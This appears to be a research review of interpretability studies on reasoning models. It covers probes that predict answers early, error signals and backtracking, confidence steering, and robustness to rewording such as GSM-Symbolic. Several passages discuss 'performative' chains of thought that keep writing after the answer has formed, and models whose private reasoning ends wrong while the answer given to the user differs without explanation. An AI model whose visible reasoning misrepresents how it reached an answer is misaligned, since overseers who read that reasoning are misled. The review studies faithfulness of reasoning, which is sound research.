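On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted R1's choice accurately from the start, while Gemini couldn't identify it until later. Boppana and colleagues call it *performative reasoning* when the model keeps writing as if it were still working out the answer, although its activations already strongly favour one option. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave R1's eventual choice a probability of over 90% from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

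On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods started much lower and rose gradually. To put a number on the contrast, the team defined a *performativity rate*. They smoothed each method's accuracy curve and compared the slopes in every 5% of the response:

$$\text{rate} = \text{average of } \big|\,\text{slope}_{\text{probe}} - \text{slope}_{\text{Gemini}}\,\big|$$

In an invented example, accuracy rises in a straight line over the response, from 0.85 to 0.95 for the probe and from 0.25 to 0.95 for Gemini. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.70, and the rate is the difference between them, 0.60. The team also calculated the rate using forced answers instead of the probe.

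| Model and questions | Rate with probe | Rate with forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between the two sets of questions is very large for R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. A rate near zero means the two methods improved at the same pace, but one could still be well ahead throughout. The team trained the probes only on MMLU, so a slow rise on GPQA-Diamond could be partly because the probes transfer poorly. Forced answers don't have this problem, and for R1 they give almost the same rate.

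Gemini's instructions also affect the size of the gap. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. On an easy question, Gemini had to wait until the text leaned towards an option, even if it could have answered from the question alone. The gap shows that R1's text doesn't indicate its likely answer, but a well-informed reader might still expect that answer.

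The team also compared R1 with smaller models trained on its output. On MMLU, the probe could generally predict the answer earlier in larger models. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the response. This fits Jia and Mu's finding, later in 2026, that mistakes in the written steps do more damage when a task is hard for the model.

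### Stopping when the probe is confident

If the later text isn't needed, a system can save computation by stopping the model early. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's probability for one option reached a threshold, and took that option as the answer. On MMLU, a threshold of 95% kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The paper's abstract instead reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.

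Even on the questions where the paper finds genuine reasoning, R1 wrote much of its text after the probe could predict a good answer. But an average can hide cases in which the later text matters. One MMLU question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's probability for the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. A system that stopped R1 when the probe reached 90% would have returned the Python 2 answer.

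### Backtracking and sudden realisations

*Reasoning Theater* also examined the steps where a model seems to change its mind. Gemini marked the places where R1 corrected itself, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered earlier reasoning. The team classed a response as high-confidence if the probe gave one option at least 90% from start to finish. This was true of 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses. The table shows the number of marked steps per step of reasoning.

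| Type of step | High-confidence responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

Such steps were about twice as frequent in the less confident responses. The difference was similar for GPT-OSS, at 0.096 per step against 0.053. The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that these steps occur "almost exclusively in responses where probes show large belief shifts". High-confidence responses had them at nearly half the rate of less confident responses, and the less confident group includes every response that was ever below 90%, whether or not the probe's prediction shifted much.

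A hard question might also lower the probe's confidence and make the model reconsider more often, without either effect causing the other. Timing is a better test of whether one leads to the other. Boppana and colleagues looked for places where the probability of the leading option changed by at least 0.2 from one step to the next, then checked whether a marked step was more likely within the following ten steps. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after such a shift on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the marked steps seemed to come before the shifts instead. The results also changed substantially with the threshold and the number of steps. The team concluded that there was no consistent relationship in timing, so the experiment doesn't show what triggers backtracking.

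### Arithmetic answers that form during the writing

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026; an earlier version was titled *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*) reports a different pattern on controlled arithmetic. In a typical problem, "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", the model writes "B = 5" before it reaches "A = 6".

They trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position. Single-token probes can work here because problems of the same type share a format, so the token at a given position always has the same role. No sum appeared in both the training and test sets.

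The best probe for Qwen2.5-7B's final answer was right 17.9% of the time before the written steps began and at least 97% of the time once they were under way. For the intermediate result, B, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 100%. The same broad pattern held in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. When the problem gave a value directly, such as "B = 2", probes could read it before the writing began, so the lower accuracy there wasn't simply because probes fail on that part of the text.

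The 50.5% might mean that the model had partly worked out B in advance. Kudo and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from a different problem. Patching "B = 2 + 3" in the original question had almost no effect on whether Qwen wrote "B = 5", but patching the same equation in the written steps did affect it. In other model families, the question had a weak influence. The final answer also depended mainly on the most recent steps that contained the necessary values.

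This is stronger evidence than the probes alone, and it supports the paper's conclusion that the written steps reflect the computation in these problems. But the prompt included three worked examples that laid out every step, and the models followed this format, so the result doesn't show how they would work if they chose what to write.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of task in the same models. One task asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. In a model trained on such tasks, the probe's probability for the right answer rose from 0.51 with one digit left to count to 0.97 after the last one. On questions that test knowledge or common sense, the probe could predict something about the answer early on. But on almost every task, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave with no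 written reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret the early signal as a rough guess. A weak probe could also explain some of the shortfall, since theirs read one token at a time.

### A guess from the question alone

An early prediction may reflect only the answer a question usually leads to. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five models at the last token before the written reasoning. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on three yes-or-no tasks (anachronisms, social norms and sports) and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most.

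Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction, which often reversed their answers. One model, given a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, justified its new answer by writing that Messi was a basketball player. But the team steered at every token, including those of the answer, so the experiment can't show that the model's state before it began writing determined its answer. The same method rarely changed the answers of a reasoning model.

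Researchers can test whether an early probe detects a decision made in that attempt or only the model's usual answer to the question. To do this, they can have the model answer each question many times and keep the questions on which its answers vary. A probe that detects a decision should give different predictions for attempts that end in A and attempts that end in B, while one that detects only the usual answer will give the same prediction for both. *Reasoning Theater* reports accuracies averaged over different questions, so its averages can't show which of the two its probes detect.

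*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) ran a similar test with a probe that predicts whether an attempt will succeed. The probe did well when attempts at different problems were pooled, but no better than chance among attempts at the same problem (256 attempts at each of 22 problems), so it had apparently picked up how hard each problem was. The result doesn't refute Boppana and colleagues, because this probe predicted success rather than a particular answer, but it shows how much of a good pooled score can come from differences between problems.

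### A word the model is about to write

A probe might also pick up an option because the model is about to mention it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next option mentioned and the other to predict the final answer. They compared the probes at the token just before a model named a wrong option, in problems that it went on to solve. For Qwen3.5-4B on artificial logic problems, the first probe was correct 96.6% of the time. The second was correct only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by guessing.

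On MMLU questions, the order was reversed. Han and colleagues used attention probes like those in *Reasoning Theater* on Qwen3-8B, and the probes predicted the final answer much better than the option mentioned next. They predicted the final answer well above baseline before the text mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe gave the model's choice 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. So upcoming words probably don't explain the MMLU results in *Reasoning Theater*. The two experiments differed in task, model, probe and position, so it isn't clear what reversed the order.

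### A first guess that later steps check

Even if the early signal is the model's own preferred answer, the later steps may still check it. A check that confirms the answer leaves the probe's prediction unchanged, just as empty text would, so checking and empty text give different results only when the first guess is wrong.

Models do revise such guesses. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three reasoning models to answer after every sentence. In many of its solutions, GPT-OSS-20B made one or more fairly confident wrong guesses before reaching its final answer. The probability of the final answer then usually rose in one large jump, which the team calls the *commitment boundary*. On average, this jump came after 13–23% of the text in Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the task.

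Scalena and colleagues found that the point where a model settles on its answer depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty. The results may differ because Scalena and colleagues left out questions the model got right without any written reasoning, where written reasoning is most likely to look performative.

They tested whether the text after the boundary matters by altering 20% of the numbers either before or after it. GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 95% of runs when the changes came after the boundary, but in only 61% when they came before. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly replaced the text of steps during which the probability of the answer barely moved, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

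These results show that the later text is often unnecessary once the answer has formed. But when Scalena and colleagues made changes after the boundary, they left the original derivation intact, so the model could still take its answer from there. They also caution that the later text may have uses that a forced answer doesn't measure.

A better control would give the model a wrong first guess. Researchers could steer its activations towards a wrong option for the first few tokens only, then compare the answers it gives when forced to answer right after those tokens with the answers it gives after finishing its reasoning. If the model is right much more often after finishing, the later steps can correct a bad guess, even though they usually appear to do nothing. To check that the content of those steps causes the correction, and not just the end of the steering, researchers could replace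 them with unrelated text of the same length.

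## Does a model notice its errors, and is that why it backtracks?

Suppose a reasoning model writes "Dallas is in California" and then "Wait, Dallas is in Texas". If it backtracked because it noticed the mistake, its activations must differ between wrong steps and correct ones, and this error signal must make it more likely to backtrack. What it writes next must also correct the mistake.

A model might have an internal signal that it has made an error and never act on it. It might also write "Wait" out of habit and find the mistake only when it rechecks its work. Fixing a mistake after writing "Wait" therefore doesn't show that the model had noticed it beforehand.

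### Probes that predict whether an answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for an error signal in six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each chain of thought wherever the model wrote a phrase like "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively", then merged the pieces so that each contained one answer to the problem. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check each answer against the true one. They then trained a probe on the last-layer activation at the end of each piece to predict whether its answer was right, and in many cases a linear probe was enough.

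For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 on school mathematics, 0.84 on competition problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. On the logic puzzles, a probe trained on the competition problems scored 0.63, only slightly below the one trained on the puzzles themselves. A probe trained on school mathematics scored 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Correctness seems hard to read from this model's activations on logic puzzles, whichever problems the probe was trained on.

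The probes' probabilities were also fairly well calibrated: of the answers given an 80% chance of being right, about 80% were. When Zhang and colleagues stopped a model as soon as the probe was confident enough, they saved up to 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy. They conclude that the models have information about correctness but don't use it efficiently. The intermediate answers support this. The researchers split the text where a model began to recheck its work or try another approach, and most of the stronger models' intermediate answers were correct, so many of these restarts must have come after a right answer.

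A probe could also do well by detecting how hard the problem is, as the one in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* apparently did. This would help explain why the Llama probe was already correct about 65% of the time a tenth of the way through a piece, compared with 79% at the end.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether the error signal concerns a particular solution by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They had each model solve 50 problems five times. For Qwen2.5-3B, their probe gave wrong solutions an average error score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.56 and 0.36, but for Qwen2.5-14B they were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.45. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions. The study included only one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained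 on DeepSeek-R1's output, and for that model the difference was not significant and, if anything, went the other way. The evidence that the signal concerns a particular solution is therefore weakest for reasoning models, the kind that backtrack.

The 3-billion-parameter model rated its confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5, against 4.87 for right ones. A probe that used only the activations after the first step reached an AUROC of 0.79 at predicting whether the solution would fail, while a classifier that read the text of that step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues call this hidden awareness of errors. But if the first step is sound, the model hasn't yet made an error to detect. The probe may instead be picking up a poor choice of method or a gap in what the model knows.

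The team also tried to use the signal to improve the models' answers. Removing the probe's direction while the models wrote changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Letting the probe choose among 12 solutions was less accurate than taking the most common answer (62% against 75% for the 3-billion-parameter model). They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". That conclusion is too strong, because they measured whether the models' answers improved, not whether the models backtracked. An error signal could make a model recheck its work without making it better at mathematics.

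### A check that only compares digits

Some models have a superficial mechanism for detecting errors. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to judge the validity of short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." A model succeeded only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted a matching one without the error. Success rates ranged from about 60% to 99%.

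The researchers traced these verdicts to a small set of attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which they call *consistency heads*. These heads attended strongly from one number to the other when the digits of the sum matched those of the final answer, and less strongly when they differed.

A check like this should miss an error that the solution repeats, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four models had great difficulty with such cases, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B succeeded on only 12% of the pairs. When the researchers copied in the activations of six consistency heads from a prompt in which the two numbers disagreed, the model rejected many of the solutions with repeated errors.

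All the models completed sums such as "5 + 8 =" correctly every time. But in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads had compared the digits. Adding an activation from layer 22 back in at layer 1 raised accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points. The same timing problem makes models fail two-step questions.

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied only small models and sums of two single-digit numbers, but their result suggests how rechecking could help a model that has no error signal. If the model writes "Wait, 5 + 8 = 13" after the faulty line, the text contains two different answers to the same sum, and even a simple comparison of digits can detect the difference.

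### What happens when a model has to check its answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, traced error correction in a model from an internal signal to the corrected answer. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, showed it each answer and asked whether that answer was correct, then asked for a second answer.

The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it rejected and even 27% of the wrong answers it accepted. In both cases, only about a third of the new answers were right. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

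The researchers trained probes on the activation at the line break just after the answer, before the model had processed the request to check it. The probes predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and whether the answer was right. They also weakly predicted which changed answers would be right (0.614), which the model's visible behaviour didn't predict at all.

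To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages. Gemma could then hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original layer-30 activation at the line break recovered about 74% of this ability. Restoring activations at some later tokens recovered none of it, although probes could predict the verdict at those tokens too.

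Removing only the activation at the line break had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. Removing both activations did more damage than removing only the answer token's. So Gemma computes something about the quality of its answer, and its verdict depends on that computation.

But Kumaran and colleagues told the model to check, whereas a reasoning model writes "Wait" without being told to. They suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on this signal during a chain of thought, but they didn't test that. They also chose trivia questions because answering them involves no written reasoning to go back to.

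### A direction that makes a model write "Wait"

Other researchers have started instead from places where models backtrack and looked for what comes before them. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, with the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. They had GPT-4o mark the backtracking in 300 of the reasoning model's chains of thought. To get a direction, they averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each marked place and subtracted the average over the text in general. These tokens usually fall near the start of the sentence before the backtracking, so the direction doesn't come from the word "Wait" itself.

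The researchers ran the same text through both models and obtained a direction from each. The directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical. Adding either one to the reasoning model's activations at layer 10 made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither had this effect on the base model. The base model's direction doesn't directly raise the score of "Wait", so later layers must be responding to it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something that the reasoning model learned to use as a cue for backtracking.

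It is unclear what the direction represents. It was active in much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. The team thinks it is one of several cues for backtracking. They selected it because it comes before backtracking, not because it follows mistakes, so it could represent doubt, a lull in the argument or something else.

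In one control, adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "Wait" more often, though less than the direction did, and the text stayed coherent. Perhaps the noise caused small errors that the model noticed, or perhaps this model tends to write "Wait" when its activations are unusual.

### Confidence and repeated answers

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied *answer proposals*, which are sentences where a model arrives at an answer and could plausibly finish soon afterwards. "Therefore, I think the answer is 107" counts, but "Maybe the answer is 107" doesn't. They used a language model to find these sentences in about 9,400 runs by three models on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

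| Model | Runs with only one distinct answer | Average proposals in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 |

At least half of the answers the model proposed before its last one were immediately followed by a word like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". If the model usually wrote these words because it had detected a wrong answer, we would expect the answer to change more often. Sometimes the model may have checked the answer and found no error, or fixed a step that didn't affect the answer. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times in a run, it has failed to catch its error, however often it writes "Wait".

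The researchers then asked whether a model's confidence determines if it stops or continues. After each proposal, they added a sentence asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They split the proposals at the median rating and took the difference between the average activations:

$$v_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{p \in M^+} h(p) - \frac{1}{|M^-|}\sum_{q \in M^-} h(q)$$

$M^+$ contains 100 proposals with high ratings, $M^-$ contains 100 with low ratings, and $h$ is the activation at the end of the added sentence. A second direction, for commitment, is the average activation at final proposals minus the average at earlier ones.

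They steered the models once forwards and once backwards along each direction and measured the gap between the two results. The first gap in the table is in the probability that the next word after a proposal is a backtracking word, and the second is in the confidence rating.

| Model | Direction | Gap in backtracking probability | Gap in confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.59 | 4.7 |
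| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | 0.74 | 6.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which was built for that purpose, even though the two came from activations at different places in the text. The commitment direction had little effect on confidence. We would expect this if confidence influences the decision to backtrack and not the other way round.

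Part of the asymmetry may simply arise because the commitment direction mostly promotes particular words, which wouldn't be expected to change a rating. When the team translated this direction into words with the logit lens, its negative end gave words such as "However" and "But". For Olmo, the confidence direction gave "questionable" at one end and "flawless" at the other, so it seems to represent something more general. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the relevant layers.

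When Cheng and colleagues reworded a proposal to sound confident, the chance that a backtracking word came next barely changed, while steering a single token reduced it sharply. But adding a second, confident sentence after the proposal worked better than steering at getting the models to finish.

### Does the model use this confidence when nobody steers it?

Cheng and colleagues also measured how strongly the confidence direction was present at each proposal in ordinary runs. In Olmo and Qwen, its strength correlated with whether the model stopped there (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64). The models' stated confidence correlated less with stopping (0.33 and 0.26). In the DeepSeek model, the direction's strength did not correlate with stopping. But in all three models, backtracking words became less likely as the direction grew stronger.

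The DeepSeek model learned by imitating another model's reasoning, while the other two also went through reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping, but this is only a guess, because they compared just one model with two others. They also noticed runs in which the model settled for an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem, so high confidence is not the only reason to stop.

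These results make it likely that something like confidence influences backtracking, but a model can have low confidence without having detected an error. It can be unsure of a right answer because the problem is hard or because it hasn't checked the answer yet. *Reasoning Theater* similarly found more backtracking in responses where its probe was less confident, but no consistent relationship in timing.

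If backtracking mostly corrected errors, suppressing it should lower accuracy. Steering the model towards confidence from an earlier proposal onwards removed about four further proposals and 1,300 tokens per run, with little loss of accuracy. But the team chose the steering strength partly to keep accuracy stable. In a fairer test, they applied a fixed, weak strength from the start of each run. This steering shortened the runs by 8% to 20%, and Olmo's accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When the steering began after 5,000 tokens, accuracy was 79.2%. This suggests early doubts are more useful than late ones, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences amount to a few runs.

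### Errors that a model repairs without saying so

The studies of confidence provide little evidence on whether a model's revisions fix its errors. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They started a reasoning model's private reasoning with a passage containing an error, such as "3 + 4 = 6", and let the model continue.

Qwen3-4B often corrected the mistake openly in its reasoning, doing so in 42.7% of school mathematics problems and 81.9% of competition problems. Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did so in less than 6% of the school problems. Yet in 55% to 78% of these problems, their private reasoning ended with a wrong result and they then gave the user the right one. In one case, the reasoning ended with $20 and the model answered $18.

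Jia and Mu's earlier study also found models reaching right answers without mentioning a mistake. Phan and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that the model ignores its reasoning and solves the problem again while writing the answer. They hid the question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to go on, and the model still gave some right answers. The effect also persisted on new problems that the model couldn't have memorised.

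They then averaged the activations over the final answers in runs where the model had silently recovered, and subtracted the average for ordinary runs. They call the difference the *critique vector*. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the logit lens mapped it to words such as "Wait", "but" and "however". Adding it to Qwen3-4B's activations raised accuracy on the faulty school problems from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

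This is the most direct evidence that an internal direction affects whether a model repairs a mistake. It's less clear that the direction represents noticing the mistake. The team compared runs where the model had just read a faulty passage with runs where it hadn't, and the direction may partly reflect that difference. They also report that, among runs containing faulty reasoning, activations differ between those that recovered and those that didn't. Adding the vector sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions, as a general increase in doubt would.

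The inserted mistakes may also be unusually easy to spot. When the models reasoned without interference, they followed a wrong conclusion with a right answer in at most 1.9% of cases. A model's own errors tend to come from something it doesn't know or can't do reliably, so it is less likely to catch them than a false sum someone else inserted.

### Changing course without words

Models that reason without writing can also switch answers. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeatedly passes its activations through the same four layers before answering. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of repetitions, so it can answer after any of them, and the researchers could see which option it would choose after each one.

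When asked what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if the model favoured one option for at least three steps in a row, later favoured another for at least three, and ended on the second. This happened in 32% of cases across 260 multiple-choice questions.

In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their categories cover only the three wrong options, so a third would be fairer. The 72% may also reflect which option the model starts with more than why it switches. If it usually starts with the most similar wrong option, that will usually be the one it abandons, whatever makes it switch. It would be better to compare how often the model leaves a wrong option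 with how often it leaves the right one.

The paper describes backtracking as beneficial because accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking than in cases without. This doesn't show that backtracking caused the difference, since the two groups contain different cases. The model may backtrack more often on questions where it can find the answer.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. The model switched to the right option 52% of the time. If the 34% gap is in percentage points, accuracy without backtracking was about 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options. If it is a relative difference, accuracy without backtracking was about 39%.

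A more informative test would compare Huginn's answer just before a switch with its final answer in the same case, which is possible because Huginn can answer after any step. By the paper's figures, all the answers before the switch were wrong and 52% of the final ones were right, which would be a large gain. But either Huginn never abandoned a right answer, or the figures leave out the cases where it did, and including those would reduce the gain. Even a real gain would show only that the extra steps help, because the later steps could favour a better answer without anything in the model detecting that the first one was wrong.

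The best evidence that Huginn's process responds to the problem is that it took 54% more steps to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

### When the opening word decides

The first word of a response, written before any of the reasoning, can affect whether a model backtracks. That word shouldn't matter much if the model backtracks because it detects errors. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) changed only the start of the response in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. When it began with "Okay" or "Alright", the models consistently wrote long solutions that went back and checked earlier steps. When it began with "To", they tended to write a short solution without going back.

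The opening word can't reflect an error, because the model hasn't written any steps yet. The researchers trace the effect to the training data, which mixed direct solutions from one DeepSeek model with backtracking solutions from another. Nothing in the data showed why a problem had one kind of solution rather than the other, so the models learned to rely on superficial cues.

By default, the models often chose poorly when to reason at length. On questions such as the capital of France, they tended to reason at length, which made them less accurate. On sums in base 7, they tended to work straight through without backtracking, and forcing them to start with a word like "Okay" raised accuracy by up to 60%. If errors reliably triggered backtracking, the models should have backtracked on the base-7 sums without being forced to start with such a word.

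This is good evidence that habit influences how much these models backtrack, but it doesn't rule out error detection within a response. Opening with "Okay" may put the model into a style with frequent rechecking, while an error signal still affects where it rechecks. The habit is also useful, since the same openings improved accuracy on mathematics problems. That agrees with the earlier finding that backtracking sentences can strongly affect the final answer, even though many written self-checks have almost no effect.

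### An experiment that would test the whole chain

Researchers could test the error signal, its effect on backtracking and the repair together, starting with the model's own mistakes. They would sample the next step many times from the same point in a chain of thought, then keep pairs of one correct and one faulty step. Both steps follow the same text, so the difficulty of the problem can't explain a difference between them. A probe trained on the model's activations for these pairs would give a direction for errors, provided it also outperformed a classifier given only the text.

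The researchers would then reverse the signal, adding the direction after a sound step and removing it after a faulty one. If error detection causes backtracking, they should see this:

| | Signal unchanged | Signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound step | The model carries on | The model rechecks the step and keeps it |
| Faulty step | The model rechecks the step and repairs it | The model carries on with the mistake |

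If backtracking is only a habit, the model should recheck about equally often in all four cases. A random direction and the general confidence direction would serve as controls. If the confidence direction affected rechecking just as much as the error signal, the model would be responding to doubt rather than to a particular error. A model that responds to a particular error should also go back to the step where researchers added the signal, such as the third of five.

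The researchers could also test the repair separately by removing the signal after a faulty step and writing "Wait" themselves. If the model then fixed the mistake as often as usual, that would mean the signal affects when the model checks its work but not how well it does so.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full. Kumaran and colleagues came close, but they told the model when to check, and their interventions tested its verdict, not its corrections. Phan and colleagues measured repairs, but they inserted the mistakes and used a direction taken from the final answer.

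A small artificial task would make the experiment easier. In *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zhuri and colleagues, 2026), a model with 3 million parameters plays a number game. It must combine some of six numbers to reach a target, and it writes "BACK" when it returns to an earlier position. A program can work out exactly whether the target is still reachable from any position, so no language model has to judge which steps were mistakes. By the end of a game, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right. But none of the directions the team found consistently improved the model's play when used for steering.

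Even here, "BACK" doesn't always mark a mistake. In one training example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The solution multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, then goes back, even though the target was still reachable: 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. The search program that wrote the training examples uses rules of thumb to judge which positions look promising, and a model trained on these examples may go back for the same reasons. Researchers would therefore need to compare how often the model writes "BACK" at real dead ends and at positions that only look bad.

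## Do correct answers survive a change of wording?

If a model finds "Austin" by first working out "Texas", it should still answer "Austin" when asked for the seat of government of the state that Dallas is in. Names and phrasing aren't part of a problem's structure, so changing them shouldn't affect a method that works on that structure. A model that relies on having seen similar text may answer wrongly when the wording changes. Researchers can test this simply by rewording problems and marking the answers.

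### Six kinds of change

Take the problem "Olivia has 12 apples and gives 5 to a friend. How many does she have left?" Researchers can change it in several ways, and each change tests something different.

| Change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "After giving a friend 5 of her 12 apples, how many does Olivia still have?" | Dependence on exact phrasing |
| New names | Mei has 12 pens | Dependence on particular names and settings |
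| New numbers | Olivia has 31 apples and gives away 14 | Memory of the answer, but also arithmetic |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Three of the apples are green." | Choosing the quantities that matter |
| Scrambled layout | The words in reverse order, with the rule for undoing it | Restoring the text and then solving the problem |
| Removed question | The last sentence is missing | Recognising the problem, or guessing what it asks |

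A model that has memorised the answer to a problem can still get it right after the problem is paraphrased or a name is changed, because the correct answer stays the same and the model may recognise the problem. If the numbers change, the memorised answer is wrong, but the model can still succeed with a memorised procedure, such as subtracting the second number from the first.

### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known rewording test. The team, mostly at Apple, started from GSM8K, a set of over 8,000 school mathematics problems so widely used that many models had probably seen some of the test questions in training. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems.

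Most models did better on the original problems than on a typical set of variants. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Accuracy also varied from set to set, with a gap of more than 12 points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets.

Irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy the most, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

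Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and later researchers questioned the statistics.

### How much of the drop is noise?

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. This is sampling noise. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of all such questions correctly, its number of correct answers on a random set of $N$ has a standard deviation of

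$$\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}$$

If a model is right 80% of the time, its score on a set of 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points through chance alone, so a gap of 12 points isn't surprising.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) made this objection and tested each model's drop separately. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no statistically significant difference. Those 21 may still have been affected, because a test with only 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of five points. Analysing models from different families together gave weak evidence of a real decline.

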